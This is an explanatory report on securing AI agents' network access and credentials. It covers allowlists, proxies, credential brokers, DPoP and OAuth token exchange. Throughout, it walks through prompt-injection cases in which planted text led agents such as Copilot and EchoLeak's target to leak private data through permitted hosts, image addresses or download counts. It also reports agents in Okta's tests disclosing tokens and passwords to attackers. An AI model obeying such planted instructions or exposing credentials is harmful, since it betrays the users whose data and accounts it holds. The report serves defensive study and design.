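- Google added instructions to the text that guides its model. The agent kept the same tools.
- GitHub called the problem a known limitation of its design and said it was looking at further restrictions.

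Guan recommends giving each agent only the tools and secrets its job requires. A rule of one repository per session would not have helped here, because the secrets and the comments belonged to the same repository. The attack is somewhat limited because GitHub by default withholds secrets from pull requests that come from outsiders' copies of a repository, and Copilot starts work on an issue only after someone with access assigns it. But if the attack succeeds, the attacker gets the keys and can use them from another machine.

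### Hosts that forward or record requests

A permitted host can also pass data to a destination that is not on the list. This happened in EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an organisation's mail and documents. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the flaw on behalf of Aim Labs, the research group that discovered it.

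One attack on Copilot began with an email to someone in an organisation, who did not have to click anything. When Copilot later used the email to answer a question, the planted text could make it take private information from elsewhere and include it in the address of an image. The user's browser would then request the image automatically, sending the information out with the request.

Microsoft had anticipated leaks through images. Copilot's web page had a content security policy, a list of hosts from which the browser may load material, much like an egress allowlist. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the researchers looked for a way to send data out through hosts on that list, especially those of Microsoft's SharePoint and Teams. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, reports that they found one in a Teams service that fetched web addresses on request. The browser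 contacted only Microsoft's server, which then contacted the attacker's. The attack also evaded a Microsoft filter meant to recognise prompt injection.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed its service by the time it published the advisory in June. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft said it knew of no attacks on customers. Anthropic's later fix for Cowork addresses a similar danger. Its new proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf.

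Other lists failed because of what they contained. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* collects several examples. By default, the browser tool in Google's coding program Antigravity could visit a site where anyone can create a page that records incoming requests. Salesforce's list for its Agentforce product still included a domain whose registration had lapsed. Researchers bought the domain and, in a test, received customer data from an agent. Salesforce corrected the list and added a mechanism to stop its agent from producing links to untrusted sites.

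Even a request that only reads a page can carry information. Claude Code used to fetch any page on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, without asking the user. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that an attacker could direct the agent to files in the attacker's own repositories there. The site counts downloads, so the choice of files could encode a message. INCIBE rates the flaw as medium, and MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026) classes it as an overly permissive list. A proxy that decrypted the traffic and allowed only GET requests would have let these downloads through.

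### The lethal trifecta

The thefts described so far all depended on the lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and external communication. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, although a manipulated agent may still delete files or give its owner false information.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) counts making a web request, loading an image, and showing the user a link to click as external communication. By this definition, Ana's allowlist limits the agent's external communication but does not prevent it.

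As Thoughtworks pointed out, a mail account alone meets all three conditions. It also receives password-reset messages for other accounts. Willison imagines an email that asks the agent to forward these messages to the attacker and delete them from the inbox. An attacker who succeeded could get into accounts that Ana had never connected to her agent.

Most vendors in Willison's examples closed the route through which data had escaped. This offers less protection to someone like Ana, who assembles her own set of tools, because each tool may be safe on its own and no vendor is responsible for the combination. Invariant's test shows that even one tool can be enough to leak data, since the GitHub server gave the agent access to private data, text written by strangers and a place to publish.

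An attack can still fail when all three conditions are met. Models have become much better at ignoring planted instructions. Anthropic reports that attackers on one benchmark succeeded against its Opus 4.7 model about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, and 5% to 6% of the time when they could adapt over 100 attempts. In August 2026, the company published a test in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against newer models running in Claude Code's auto mode, which screens the agent's actions. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, ran the test, but Anthropic commissioned it, and it covered 72 scenarios. Willison welcomed the result but asked for more independent confirmation. He doubted, for example, that auto mode could stop instructions to run a malicious software package that looked like an ordinary part of the job.

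These figures concern how often an attacker can direct the agent. They don't change what the permitted connections can carry when an attacker does.

### Checking more than the host name

An allowlist still helps against an attacker who needs their own server. In a February 2026 test, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt that asked it to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the network and on the files the agent could read would reliably have prevented this. The network limit would have worked only if the attacker chose a host that was not permitted, while the file limit would have protected the credentials whichever host the attacker chose.

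With a proxy that decrypts traffic, Ana could add a rule for each of her three hosts:

- requests to the model provider must use Ana's own credential;
- requests to the code host may write only to the repository she is working on;
- letters may go only to addresses she has approved.

The rule for the model provider would have stopped the uploads from Claude's sandbox. The rule for the code host would have stopped Invariant's attack if the user had been working on a private repository, but not if they had been working on the public one. In that case, the proxy would also have to stop the agent from reading the private repositories.

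Such rules take work to write and maintain, because each service puts the account, resource and recipient in a different part of the request. The proxy also has access to everything it decrypts, and it can have faults. Anthropic says that the established isolation software in its products has been dependable and that the part that failed was the allowlist proxy it built itself.

### Separate sandboxes and closed outlets

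Ana could instead divide the work between sandboxes, each with its own allowlist. An agent in one could browse the web without access to her files, and an agent in another could handle code without access to her mail. A planted web page could then mislead the browsing agent, but that agent would have no private data for the attacker to steal.

Separate sandboxes are less convenient, because Ana could no longer ask one agent to find a bug report in her mail, fix the code and tell the customer. She or another program would have to move material between the sandboxes, and that material could include planted text. For this reason, Anthropic warns against trusting another agent's summary more than the original material. Separation also does not help within the mail sandbox, where all three of Willison's conditions still hold.

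Another approach is to stop the agent from sending anything out once it has read private data. Silverlock proposes narrowing the ways an agent can send data out as its task proceeds. He acknowledges that a broad rule will also block harmless work and does not prove the remaining outputs safe. A strict version would block even ordinary correspondence, since a mail agent could not answer Marta's letter after reading it.

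OpenAI offers a restriction of this kind, called Lockdown Mode, for people at higher risk. It became available to personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026 and limits outbound requests that could carry sensitive data. Planted text can still reach the model and affect its answers. Willison approves of the design because it blocks requests using fixed rules rather than another model. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, said the mode was not meant for everyone, since it reduces functionality.

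### Mail to any recipient

Mail is the hardest of Ana's three hosts to restrict, because she needs to write to new people. If the proxy permits only her existing contacts, she has to approve each new client before the agent can write to them. An attacker who is already a contact, or who has taken over a contact's mailbox, can still receive whatever the agent sends.

Even mail that goes only to Ana could leak data. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork (a separate product from Anthropic's) that let the agent send messages to its user's inbox without approval. The messages could include images from outside websites. When the user opened a message, the request for the image could send the attacker links for downloading the user's files.

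Ana could also have the agent write drafts that she sends herself. She would then need to read every draft in full, including attachments and quoted text. People are unreliable at this kind of checking. In a study that Anthropic published to support auto mode, 1,053 paid developers were each shown one clearly dangerous command among their normal permission requests, and only 13.6% refused it.

If Ana lets the agent write to anyone, even a proxy that reads the recipient's address and the text cannot reliably tell a message to a thief from one to a new client.

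## Holding a credential and using one

Knowing a secret, being able to use it and having permission for a particular action are three different things. The writer of a planted letter can use Ana's mail token without knowing the token's value. Permission has to come from Ana, and her tokens allow more than she has agreed to. Her code-host token would let the agent overwrite a colleague's work, although she only asked it to fix a bug. A service that accepts bearer credentials cannot distinguish these cases, because it checks only the credential and its scope.

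### A pasted key in five stages

Suppose Ana's agent needs a service it has not used before and asks her for a key, which she pastes into Telegram. In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) describe a similar request from OpenClaw, which they tested for Okta, an identity management company. When they asked the agent to schedule a job on the social network X, it requested the user's login details in the chat.

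Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) divide what can happen next into five stages in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. They work for Corvic AI, which makes a product for keeping keys away from agents.

1. Introduction: a reusable secret enters through a message, a prompt template, a source file or a tool's configuration.
2. Propagation: the harness and the programs around it copy the secret as they do their normal work.
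3. Trigger: planted text, a hostile tool response or an ordinary model error leads the agent to disclose or misuse it.
4. Execution: someone uses the secret to read, change, delete or publish data, to run up computing bills, or to get into other systems.
5. Persistence: the secret goes on working outside the agent and after the session, for anyone who has a copy.

By the end of the second stage, Ana's key may be in all of these places:

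- the Telegram chat, which is not end-to-end encrypted when the other party is a bot;
- the context that the harness sends to the model provider, and any records the provider keeps;
- the transcript on her disk;
- the agent's long-term notes;
- logs of commands and tool calls;
- code that the agent wrote with the key in it;
- error messages that repeat a failed request.

Deleting the message removes only one copy of the key, so Ana has to revoke the key at the service that issued it to make every copy unusable. If the key had never entered the agent's context, most of these places would never have received a copy. The last two stages also need other measures, because an agent can make a harmful call even when the key is kept out of its context.

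### Where people keep keys now

Many of the tools that connect agents to services still depend on long-lived keys. Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, studied open-source MCP servers for Astrix, which sells credential management for agents. Skverer's team had a language model classify the README files (introductory documentation) of 5,205 GitHub repositories. The team found that 88% of servers needed credentials, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. Of the API keys, 79% reached the server through environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts.

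These percentages are rough. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real MCP server, which leaves around 3,600. The model used the documentation, not the code, and could not identify the credential type for 26.4% of servers. Even if all of those used OAuth, OAuth's share would reach only about 35%, well below that of static keys. The study dates from October 2025 and counts what software is available, not how many people use it.

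MCP gained support for OAuth in March 2025, but Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that many of the services behind MCP tools do not offer it. Users then have to supply an API key, often in a configuration file. Kirk and Daly found that when OAuth is not available, OpenClaw can keep secrets in an unencrypted configuration file that the agent can read.

Some of these files become public. GitGuardian (2026), which sells software for finding leaked secrets, counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) during 2025. That was 34% more than in 2024, although the number of commits grew by 43%. Secrets for AI services rose by 81%, to about 1.28 million. Of the commits developers made with Claude Code, 3.2% contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. GitGuardian cautions against blaming the tool alone, since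 developers decide what to publish.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) reports 24,008 distinct secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 (8.8%) were confirmed as valid. The most common valid types were Google API keys and PostgreSQL database logins. The company partly blames popular setup guides, which tell users to put keys directly into these files.

Leaked keys can work for years. When GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

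### What agents do with secrets they can read

If an agent can read a secret, the secret's safety depends partly on the agent's model. Kirk and Daly had an agent fill in an inquiry form on a mock website for a pie business. The agent put all its stored credentials, including passwords, API keys and GitHub tokens, into the email field, although nobody had asked for them. It ran on a model designed to work without the usual restrictions, so the result is weak evidence about the models most people use.

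Agents running on Anthropic's Claude models were often more careful. One refused to write code that would have exposed the live credentials in its context. But in a test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kirk and Daly assumed that an attacker had taken over the owner's Telegram account. The agent agreed to show an OAuth token on the owner's screen instead of in the chat. After a reset, it no longer remembered doing so and sent a screenshot to the chat. In another test, an agent handed over the refresh token for a Gmail account and then warned that the token was no longer safe.

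Kirk told IT Brew, in *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws*, that attackers had to work "long and slow" to trick an agent. The researchers did not publish how many attempts they made, so their tests show that agents can disclose secrets but not how often they do. The researchers recommend controlling agents' access, and Okta sells a product for doing so.

### Theft from developers' machines

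Malicious code can search the disk without the agent's help. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a programming tool with about six million installations a week. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) is the project's own account of the attack. The attackers had stolen the token Nx used to publish its packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, which let them bypass the project's normal release process. The malicious packages lacked the usual signed record of their origin, but people could still install them.

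The malicious versions were available for four hours. On each computer, a script searched for passwords and keys and uploaded what it found to a public GitHub repository. GitGuardian (2025) found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of these repositories, and about half of the secrets still worked. Two days after the first attack, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public. Those repositories contained another 82,901 secrets, including 11,168 valid ones.

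The script also tried to make AI tools on the victims' computers search for secrets. It tried this on 366 machines, but only 95 produced the file it requested, and some tools explicitly refused. The refusals gave limited protection because the script also searched the disk directly.

In September, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm. An alert from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), reported more than 500 infected packages. The worm looked for GitHub tokens and for keys to Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud accounts. Ganesan describes how it used stolen tokens to publish itself in other packages that its victims maintained.

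A second wave followed in November. GitGuardian examined data from 6,943 infected machines, most of them servers that build and test software automatically. It found 33,185 distinct secrets in 294,842 places, nearly nine copies of each on average. An owner who removes a secret from one configuration file may therefore leave several other copies for a thief to find.

### Tokens that work from anywhere

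A thief can use a stolen bearer credential from a different machine. In August 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams that companies had connected to their customer records in Salesforce. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data between 8 and 18 August. Their requests came from rented servers and from Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. The attackers then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems.

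Google, where Larsen and colleagues work, told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. The attack did not depend on a flaw in Salesforce's core software. A firewall at a customer's office could not have stopped it, because the attackers connected directly to Salesforce rather than through the customer's network.

One target, Okta, stopped the attackers with a network control. *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that they tried a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce account and failed because the company had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved IP addresses. A bearer token works from any location unless the service also checks where the request comes from. Okta says many services do not offer this check. To use it, the company had to route its employees through a VPN with fixed exit addresses.

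From October 2025, attackers used tokens stolen through Gainsight, another application that companies connect to Salesforce. Okta was again a customer and again escaped, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*. If Ana's services offered the same restriction, it would protect her against a thief in another country but not against malicious code on her laptop, which would connect from the approved address.

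### Short-lived tokens

Another way to limit the damage is to use credentials that expire quickly:

1. The agent's harness proves its identity to a server that issues tokens.
2. The server returns a token that is valid for, say, ten minutes.
3. The harness attaches the token to its requests.
4. When the token expires, the service refuses it, and the harness has to obtain another.

If a thief copies an API key that expires in 90 days, they have 12,960 times as long to use it as they would have with a new ten-minute token.

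This advantage disappears if the thief can also obtain renewals. The Drift attackers could do so because they had also stolen refresh tokens. Salesloft, the company behind Drift, and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known misuse.

Shortening a token's lifetime also does not reduce the harm proportionally, since a program can copy a lot of mail in ten minutes. According to GitGuardian, attackers used the credentials stolen in the Nx attack within two to four hours. A ten-minute token would have expired by then, but a worm can use a token as soon as it finds one.

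After the theft, Nx stopped using a stored token to publish its packages. npm now recognises the project's build pipeline (the automated system that prepares releases), and a person has to approve each release. An attacker no longer has a publishing token to copy, but can still try to misuse the pipeline.

In August 2026, an attacker took over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a widely used storage library, and added malicious code, according to Zscaler's *Tracking Shai-Hulud* (2026). The project's own pipeline then used its credential to publish the infected versions, so the attacker did not need to know the credential. The code contained a new version of the Shai-Hulud worm, which used stolen npm credentials to spread further. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) reports more than 400 affected packages.

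### Credential brokers

A credential broker holds the secret and attaches it to approved requests, so the model never receives it. Ana could use one for her code host as follows:

1. She gives the broker her token and registers the host it is for.
2. The agent receives a name for the connection, but not the token.
3. The model produces a tool call that names the connection and describes the request.
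4. The broker checks that the request is going to the registered host.
5. It attaches the token and sends the request.
6. It returns the service's answer to the agent.

The token then stays out of the chat, the context and the transcript, so the model cannot reveal it even when following planted instructions. If those instructions send the agent to an attacker's server, the broker does not attach the token, because that server is not the registered host.

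Some vaults release the secret itself. Astrix offers a free program that fetches a key from a vault when an MCP server starts and puts it into the server's environment variables. This keeps the key out of the configuration file, but the running server still holds it. A password manager offers even less protection if it gives the agent the password. In one of Kirk and Daly's tests, the user had permanently allowed access to certain items in Keychain, Apple's password store. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 fetched a Wi-Fi password from Keychain and sent it to an attacker.

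### The Corvic experiment

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested their own company's broker, Corvic Security Vault. They ran Python code inside the product's sandbox in two experiments, one with a connection to GitHub and the other with a connection to FRED, a database of economic statistics. They wrote down the expected result of every probe in advance.

The 16 probes covered seven areas. Five tested whether the vault attached the credential only for the registered host, and one tested whether an authorised request worked. The other five areas, with two probes each, were the environment variables, the file system, requests to unrelated hosts, whether the code could observe the credential, and access to the cloud's metadata service. All 16 gave the expected result.

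The code made a request to GitHub without holding a credential, and GitHub returned the account's identity. The researchers also sent requests to public "echo" services, which return whatever they receive, and found no credential in the replies. A sandbox with no access to any credential would have passed the echo tests too, so the successful GitHub request makes their results more meaningful. A search of 20 environment variables and 12 common locations for credential files also found no credential.

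The FRED connection failed because the vault put the key in a request header, while FRED requires it as a parameter in the web address. FRED returned a missing-key error. Kenney and colleagues scored working connections separately from security, so this failure is not among the 16 results. It exposed no secret, but an owner whose connection fails may be tempted to paste the key into the chat.

In a small test by the product's makers, the vault did its basic job in one configuration on one day, with only one working connection. The makers did not test redirects (replies that send a request on to another host), the theft of refresh tokens, browser tools or a registered host under an attacker's control. They also did not check how the vault encrypts its secrets or keeps customers apart. They did not test an agent with planted instructions either, although they call a standard prompt-injection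 benchmark the most valuable next step.

Kenney and colleagues also rated eight threats with and without the vault by multiplying likelihood by impact, each scored from 1 to 5. The ratings are their own judgements, not measurements.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Prompt injection through material the agent reads | 25 | 12 |
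| Secret sent to the wrong host | 20 | 4 |
| Secret found where the agent's code runs | 20 | 4 |
| Connection with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a stolen long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Wrongly configured connection | 9 | 6 |

The rating for a connection with too many permissions falls only from 20 to 15, which can mean a drop of one point on one of the two scales. The vault controls who holds a token but does not change what the service lets that token do. If Ana's code-host token can change every repository she shares, it can still do so when a broker attaches it to a request. To reduce this risk, she needs a narrower token from the code host, perhaps a read-only one, or a separate check on each action.

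### Tokens that need a private key

A broker that attaches an ordinary token still sends a bearer credential to the service. Anyone who obtains a copy, for example by breaking into the broker, can use it elsewhere. A sender-constrained token works only together with proof that the caller holds a particular private key. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an extension to OAuth, provides this proof:

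1. The client, which may be the agent's harness or a broker, creates a private key and a matching public key.
2. When it requests an access token, it uses the private key to sign a proof. The server that issues the token ties it to the public key.
3. For each later request, the client signs a new proof that names the method and address, and sends it with the token.
4. The service checks that the proof matches the request and that the signature matches the key tied to the token.

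A thief who has only the token cannot produce the proof. Okta, whose products support DPoP, says it prevents the kind of token reuse that occurred in the Drift theft. This is true as long as the thief cannot also get the private key. If Drift had kept private keys next to its tokens, the attackers might have taken both.

The proof also does not cover the body of the request, which for an email typically contains the recipient and the text. If a program between Ana's agent and the mail service changed the recipient from Marta to a stranger, the proof would still be valid. DPoP ties a request to a key, but it does not protect the content of the message or show that Ana wanted to send it.

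### Keys that stay in hardware

Malicious code may be able to copy a private key that a program keeps in a file. In a paper dated November 2026, Ganesan proposes keeping agents' keys in secure hardware, which can sign with a key without releasing it. Many laptops already have this kind of hardware, such as a TPM chip or Apple's Secure Enclave.

The proposed Agent Authenticator borrows from passkeys, which let people log in without a password. A passkey works for only one website, and the browser determines which website is asking, so a fake login page cannot get a signature for the real one. An agent cannot use passkeys by itself because each use requires a gesture from a person. Ganesan's design replaces the browser's part with the harness:

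1. A separate program, the authenticator, creates a hardware-held key for one agent at one service.
2. When the agent wants to use that service, the harness takes the service's address from the live encrypted connection. The model cannot supply a different one.
3. The authenticator checks the request against limits that the owner has signed, and then signs a challenge from the service.
4. The service checks the signature and a counter that must rise with each use. If the counter has not risen, someone may have cloned the key.
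5. The service issues a short-lived token and uses DPoP to tie it to the agent's key.

Ganesan expects that the design would have blocked both the Nx theft and the Shai-Hulud worm. Nobody has tested this, because Ganesan has not yet built a full version. Ganesan also assumes that every relevant service accepts the new method. For services that do not, the authenticator could obtain ordinary tokens through a broker. But if a developer had left an API key in a configuration file, the Nx script could still have found it.

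Secure hardware prevents a key from being copied but does not determine which program may request a signature. Most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program made a request. The authenticator would refuse requests from programs outside the agent's process family, but this check is ordinary software, so an intruder with administrator rights could defeat it.

### A broker at the network exit

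A broker can run in the proxy that carries all traffic out of the agent's sandbox. The proxy decrypts each request, checks the host and attaches the right credential. This arrangement is hard to classify under either security model, because it uses a network checkpoint to enforce a rule about which agent may use which credential.

The proxy can identify the sandbox a request came from, but not the program that sent it. If Ana's coding agent is the only program in the sandbox, a rule that adds her code-host token to requests from that sandbox is in effect a rule about the agent. If her mail agent shares the sandbox, both agents can use the token. So can a malicious package that the coding agent installs. In the Corvic experiment, for example, a test script rather than an agent made the successful request to GitHub.

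Ana could give each agent its own sandbox, or require each agent to identify itself to the broker with its own key. If the broker decides based on the agent's identity and the action, the decision is agent-centric even though it happens at the network exit. The network then provides mediation by forcing the agent's requests through the broker.

Mediation matters even if the broker protects all of Ana's secrets. A broker that only added Ana's credentials could let through an upload like Rehberger's, which used the attacker's own API key. To block such an upload, the broker would also have to reject requests that carry other credentials, as Anthropic's proxy for Cowork does.

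Keeping every credential in one place makes that place more attractive to attackers. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face, which disclosed in June 2024 that someone had gained unauthorised access to secrets its customers kept on the platform. A broker on Ana's own computer would hold only her credentials, while one run by a vendor might hold those of many customers. If the token is Ana's own, neither kind of broker makes it easier to tell from the code host's log who acted.

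## On whose behalf the agent acts

Suppose Ana's agent asks her calendar service to delete an entry. The service must first authenticate the caller, which means establishing who is calling. It must also authorise the request, which means deciding whether that caller may delete the entry.

An agent that uses the session cookie from Ana's browser impersonates her. The service treats the caller as Ana and permits whatever she may do. Under delegation, the agent has its own identity and Ana grants it limited authority. The service can then identify both parties, so it can refuse the agent something it would let Ana do herself.

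The difference appears in the service's log:

| Log field | Agent uses Ana's session | Agent has a delegated identity |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Delete "Call with Marta" | Delete "Call with Marta" |
| User | Ana | Ana |
| Acting party | None recorded | Ana's assistant |
| Authority used | Everything Ana may do | Change calendar events until 10:10 |

Services often log an agent's calls exactly as they log the user's own, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. An ordinary OAuth token usually identifies the program the user approved, but it doesn't distinguish between two agents running in that program.

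Neither log shows why the entry disappeared. If planted text in a letter caused the deletion, the second log still records it as an action Ana's assistant took for Ana. But she can use that log to tell the deletion apart from her own clicks, and she can revoke the assistant's access without losing her own.

### Exchanging one token for another

To appear in the log as Ana's delegate, the assistant needs a token that names them both. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, defined a way to get one. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, issued their specification as RFC 8693 in January 2020. It works like this:

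1. Ana logs in and approves the assistant, which receives a token that represents her, called the subject token.
2. The assistant sends the subject token to the authorisation server, which issues tokens. It adds an actor token that proves its own identity, and names the service and scope it wants.
3. The server checks both tokens and applies its own rules.
4. It issues a new signed token.
5. The assistant attaches the new token to its request, and the calendar service checks the signature and the contents.

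The new token might contain these fields:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Subject (`sub`) | ana | The person whose authority the request uses |
| Actor (`act`) | ana-assistant | The party making the request |
| Audience (`aud`) | calendar-service | The service that may accept the token |
| Scope (`scope`) | events.write | Permission to create, change and delete events |
| Expiry (`exp`) | 10:10 | The time after which the token stops working |

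If the assistant sends this token to Ana's code host, the host should reject it because the audience is wrong. The calendar should also reject it at 10:11. The scope is less exact because it covers every event in the calendar, even if Ana wanted only one deleted.

The audience field of Ana's first token names the assistant's application, so the authorisation server has to check for that application when it receives the token. According to *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026), the most common configuration mistake is to check for the final destination instead.

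According to Descope, which sells login software, a request with only a subject token produces impersonation. If the request also includes an actor token, the authorisation server can issue a token that names both parties. The subject token can also carry a `may_act` field, which lists who may exchange it. The standard leaves the server's policy to determine whether an exchange is allowed, what scope is granted and how long the new token lasts. It does not require the server to cancel the new token when Ana withdraws the old one.

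### Adding a second agent

Ana's assistant may pass part of a job to another agent. Suppose it asks a scheduling agent, run by another company, to find a free hour on Friday. The scheduling agent needs a token for Ana's calendar, and a further exchange can produce this one:

```json
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "calendar-service",
  "scope": "events.read",
  "exp": "10:05",
  "act": {
    "sub": "scheduling-agent",
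    "act": { "sub": "ana-assistant" }
  }
}
```

(A real token gives the expiry as a number of seconds.) The outer `act` names the current actor, and the nested one names the previous actor. Each additional agent adds another level of nesting. Under the standard, the calendar service bases its decision on Ana and the current actor, and treats earlier actors as information only.

The scheduling agent can read events but not change them, and its token expires five minutes before the assistant's. Security engineers call this narrowing scope attenuation. If *K*₀ is the set of things Ana may do, *K*₁ what the assistant may do for her and *K*₂ what the scheduling agent may do, the rule is:

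*K*₂ ⊆ *K*₁ ⊆ *K*₀

No agent can then pass on authority it never received. The rule also limits the damage if an attacker takes over an agent late in the chain, where agents usually have the least information about what Ana wanted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how her purpose gets lost. The first agent summarises the task, the next receives only part of the summary, and the final tool call may carry a credential that doesn't identify the user at all. The service can authenticate such a call but can't connect it to anything Ana authorised.

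Token exchange can narrow an agent's authority, but it doesn't guarantee this. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that nested actor fields record a chain of agents but don't reduce anyone's authority. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) states that a client can obtain more scope than an earlier agent in the chain had. For example, if the assistant had only read access, the scheduling agent could still request write access. A server that checked only Ana's rights might grant it, because Ana is allowed to change her own calendar.

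Some token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let the holder add restrictions to a token and pass it on without contacting the server that issued it. Token exchange, by contrast, needs a reachable server at every step. *HDP* (2026) proposes a separate delegation record that travels with the task. Each agent adds an entry to the record, and a service can check the whole history offline.

These formats have not yet produced a common solution. *AI Identity* (2026) found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain trace authority back to a person. In September 2026, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* still described the agent-specific proposals as early work that tool providers would need to adopt.

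### Taking authority back

Suppose Ana sees the scheduling agent reading entries from last year and tells her assistant to stop. The assistant may stop at once, but the scheduling agent still has a token that works until 10:05. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains that stopping a task and revoking its authority are separate operations. Ending the task may leave tokens valid at other services, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

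Tokens that agents narrow offline are the hardest to revoke, because the issuing server may have no record of the narrowed versions. South calls the problem largely unsolved. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a partial remedy. It lets services notify each other of events such as a withdrawn permission, but it helps only if the service that accepts the token listens for those notices.

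Because even a short-lived token allows many calls, South suggests also limiting the number of operations. If the scheduling agent's token allowed three calendar searches, a delay in revoking it could expose Ana to at most three unwanted searches.

After a serious compromise, Ana also needs to remove the agent's registration from each service. Otherwise, the agent's identity may still be able to obtain new tokens after she has revoked the old ones. A company can automate this removal across its systems, but Ana would have to visit the settings page of every service she had connected.

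### Standards and proposals

The latest revision of the Model Context Protocol was released on 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes it as the fifth release of the specification. The project says the revision brings authorisation closer to how services already use OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Descope counts six authorisation proposals in the release but considers most of them additions to a largely unchanged approach.

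MCP does not cover the whole path from Ana to a service. South noted in October 2025 that MCP's authorisation rules governed the connection between the agent's program and the MCP server, but did not settle how that server should then prove its authority to a service such as a code host. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) still describes trust relationships that can span several systems and organisations.

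The July revision is the first to include Enterprise-Managed Authorization for companies. It relies on the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, an IETF draft that combines token exchange with another OAuth method. An employee logs in through the company's identity provider, the system that manages staff accounts. The agent then presents proof of that login to get a token for an outside application, and the identity provider decides which applications the agent may reach. Ganesan says companies' identity providers have already adopted the method for agents. He also notes that it depends on the user's login session and provides no evidence of how the agent protects its keys.

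Two other drafts address agents more directly. OpenAI's guide cites *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, by Kasselman and colleagues, which had reached version 03 by August 2026. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent actors, because existing specifications don't define one for every type of token and lack a common way to show whether an actor is, for instance, a person or an agent. McGuinness's draft dates from April 2026 and had an expiry date of 1 November. Both drafts were individual submissions, so the IETF had not endorsed them.

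Ganesan's own proposal adds a mandate, a statement of an agent's permissions, which its owner signs with a passkey. A mandate for Ana's assistant would identify the assistant's key and list the services it may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need her fresh approval, and an expiry date. It would also state whether the assistant may delegate to other agents. If so, any mandate for those agents must stay within the limits of the first.

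Ana would sign the mandate on her laptop or phone with an ordinary passkey. A passkey normally signs a random challenge from a website, but here it signs a hash of the mandate, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. When the assistant attempts an action that needs approval, Ana's phone shows a summary and her passkey signs that one action, so nobody can reuse the approval for another.

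The component that holds the agent's keys would also record every action it signs or refuses. Each record would include a fingerprint of the previous one, and services would receive the latest fingerprint with each request. An intruder who controlled Ana's laptop could stop the recording, but the gap would be detectable.

Of these proposals, this design shows most completely who authorised what, but it still isn't fully built, and it relies on Ana reading what she signs. The developers in Anthropic's study mostly approved the dangerous command they were shown.

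South describes a similar proposal for shopping, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs one mandate for the general instruction and another for the particular purchase. If the user has authorised a purchase in advance, the agent can produce the second mandate itself, provided the purchase exactly meets the conditions in the first.

NIST has also asked for comments on the security of agents, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published a summary of the responses. NIST has an AI Agent Standards Initiative too. OpenAI's guide lists both the summary and the initiative among the frameworks that organisations are extending to cover agents, but neither gives Ana's calendar service a specification to implement.

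### The case against shared credentials

The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), from one of the foundation's community groups, argues that the most pressing threat to agent systems is that people commonly share their own credentials with agents. It compares this to giving another person your password.

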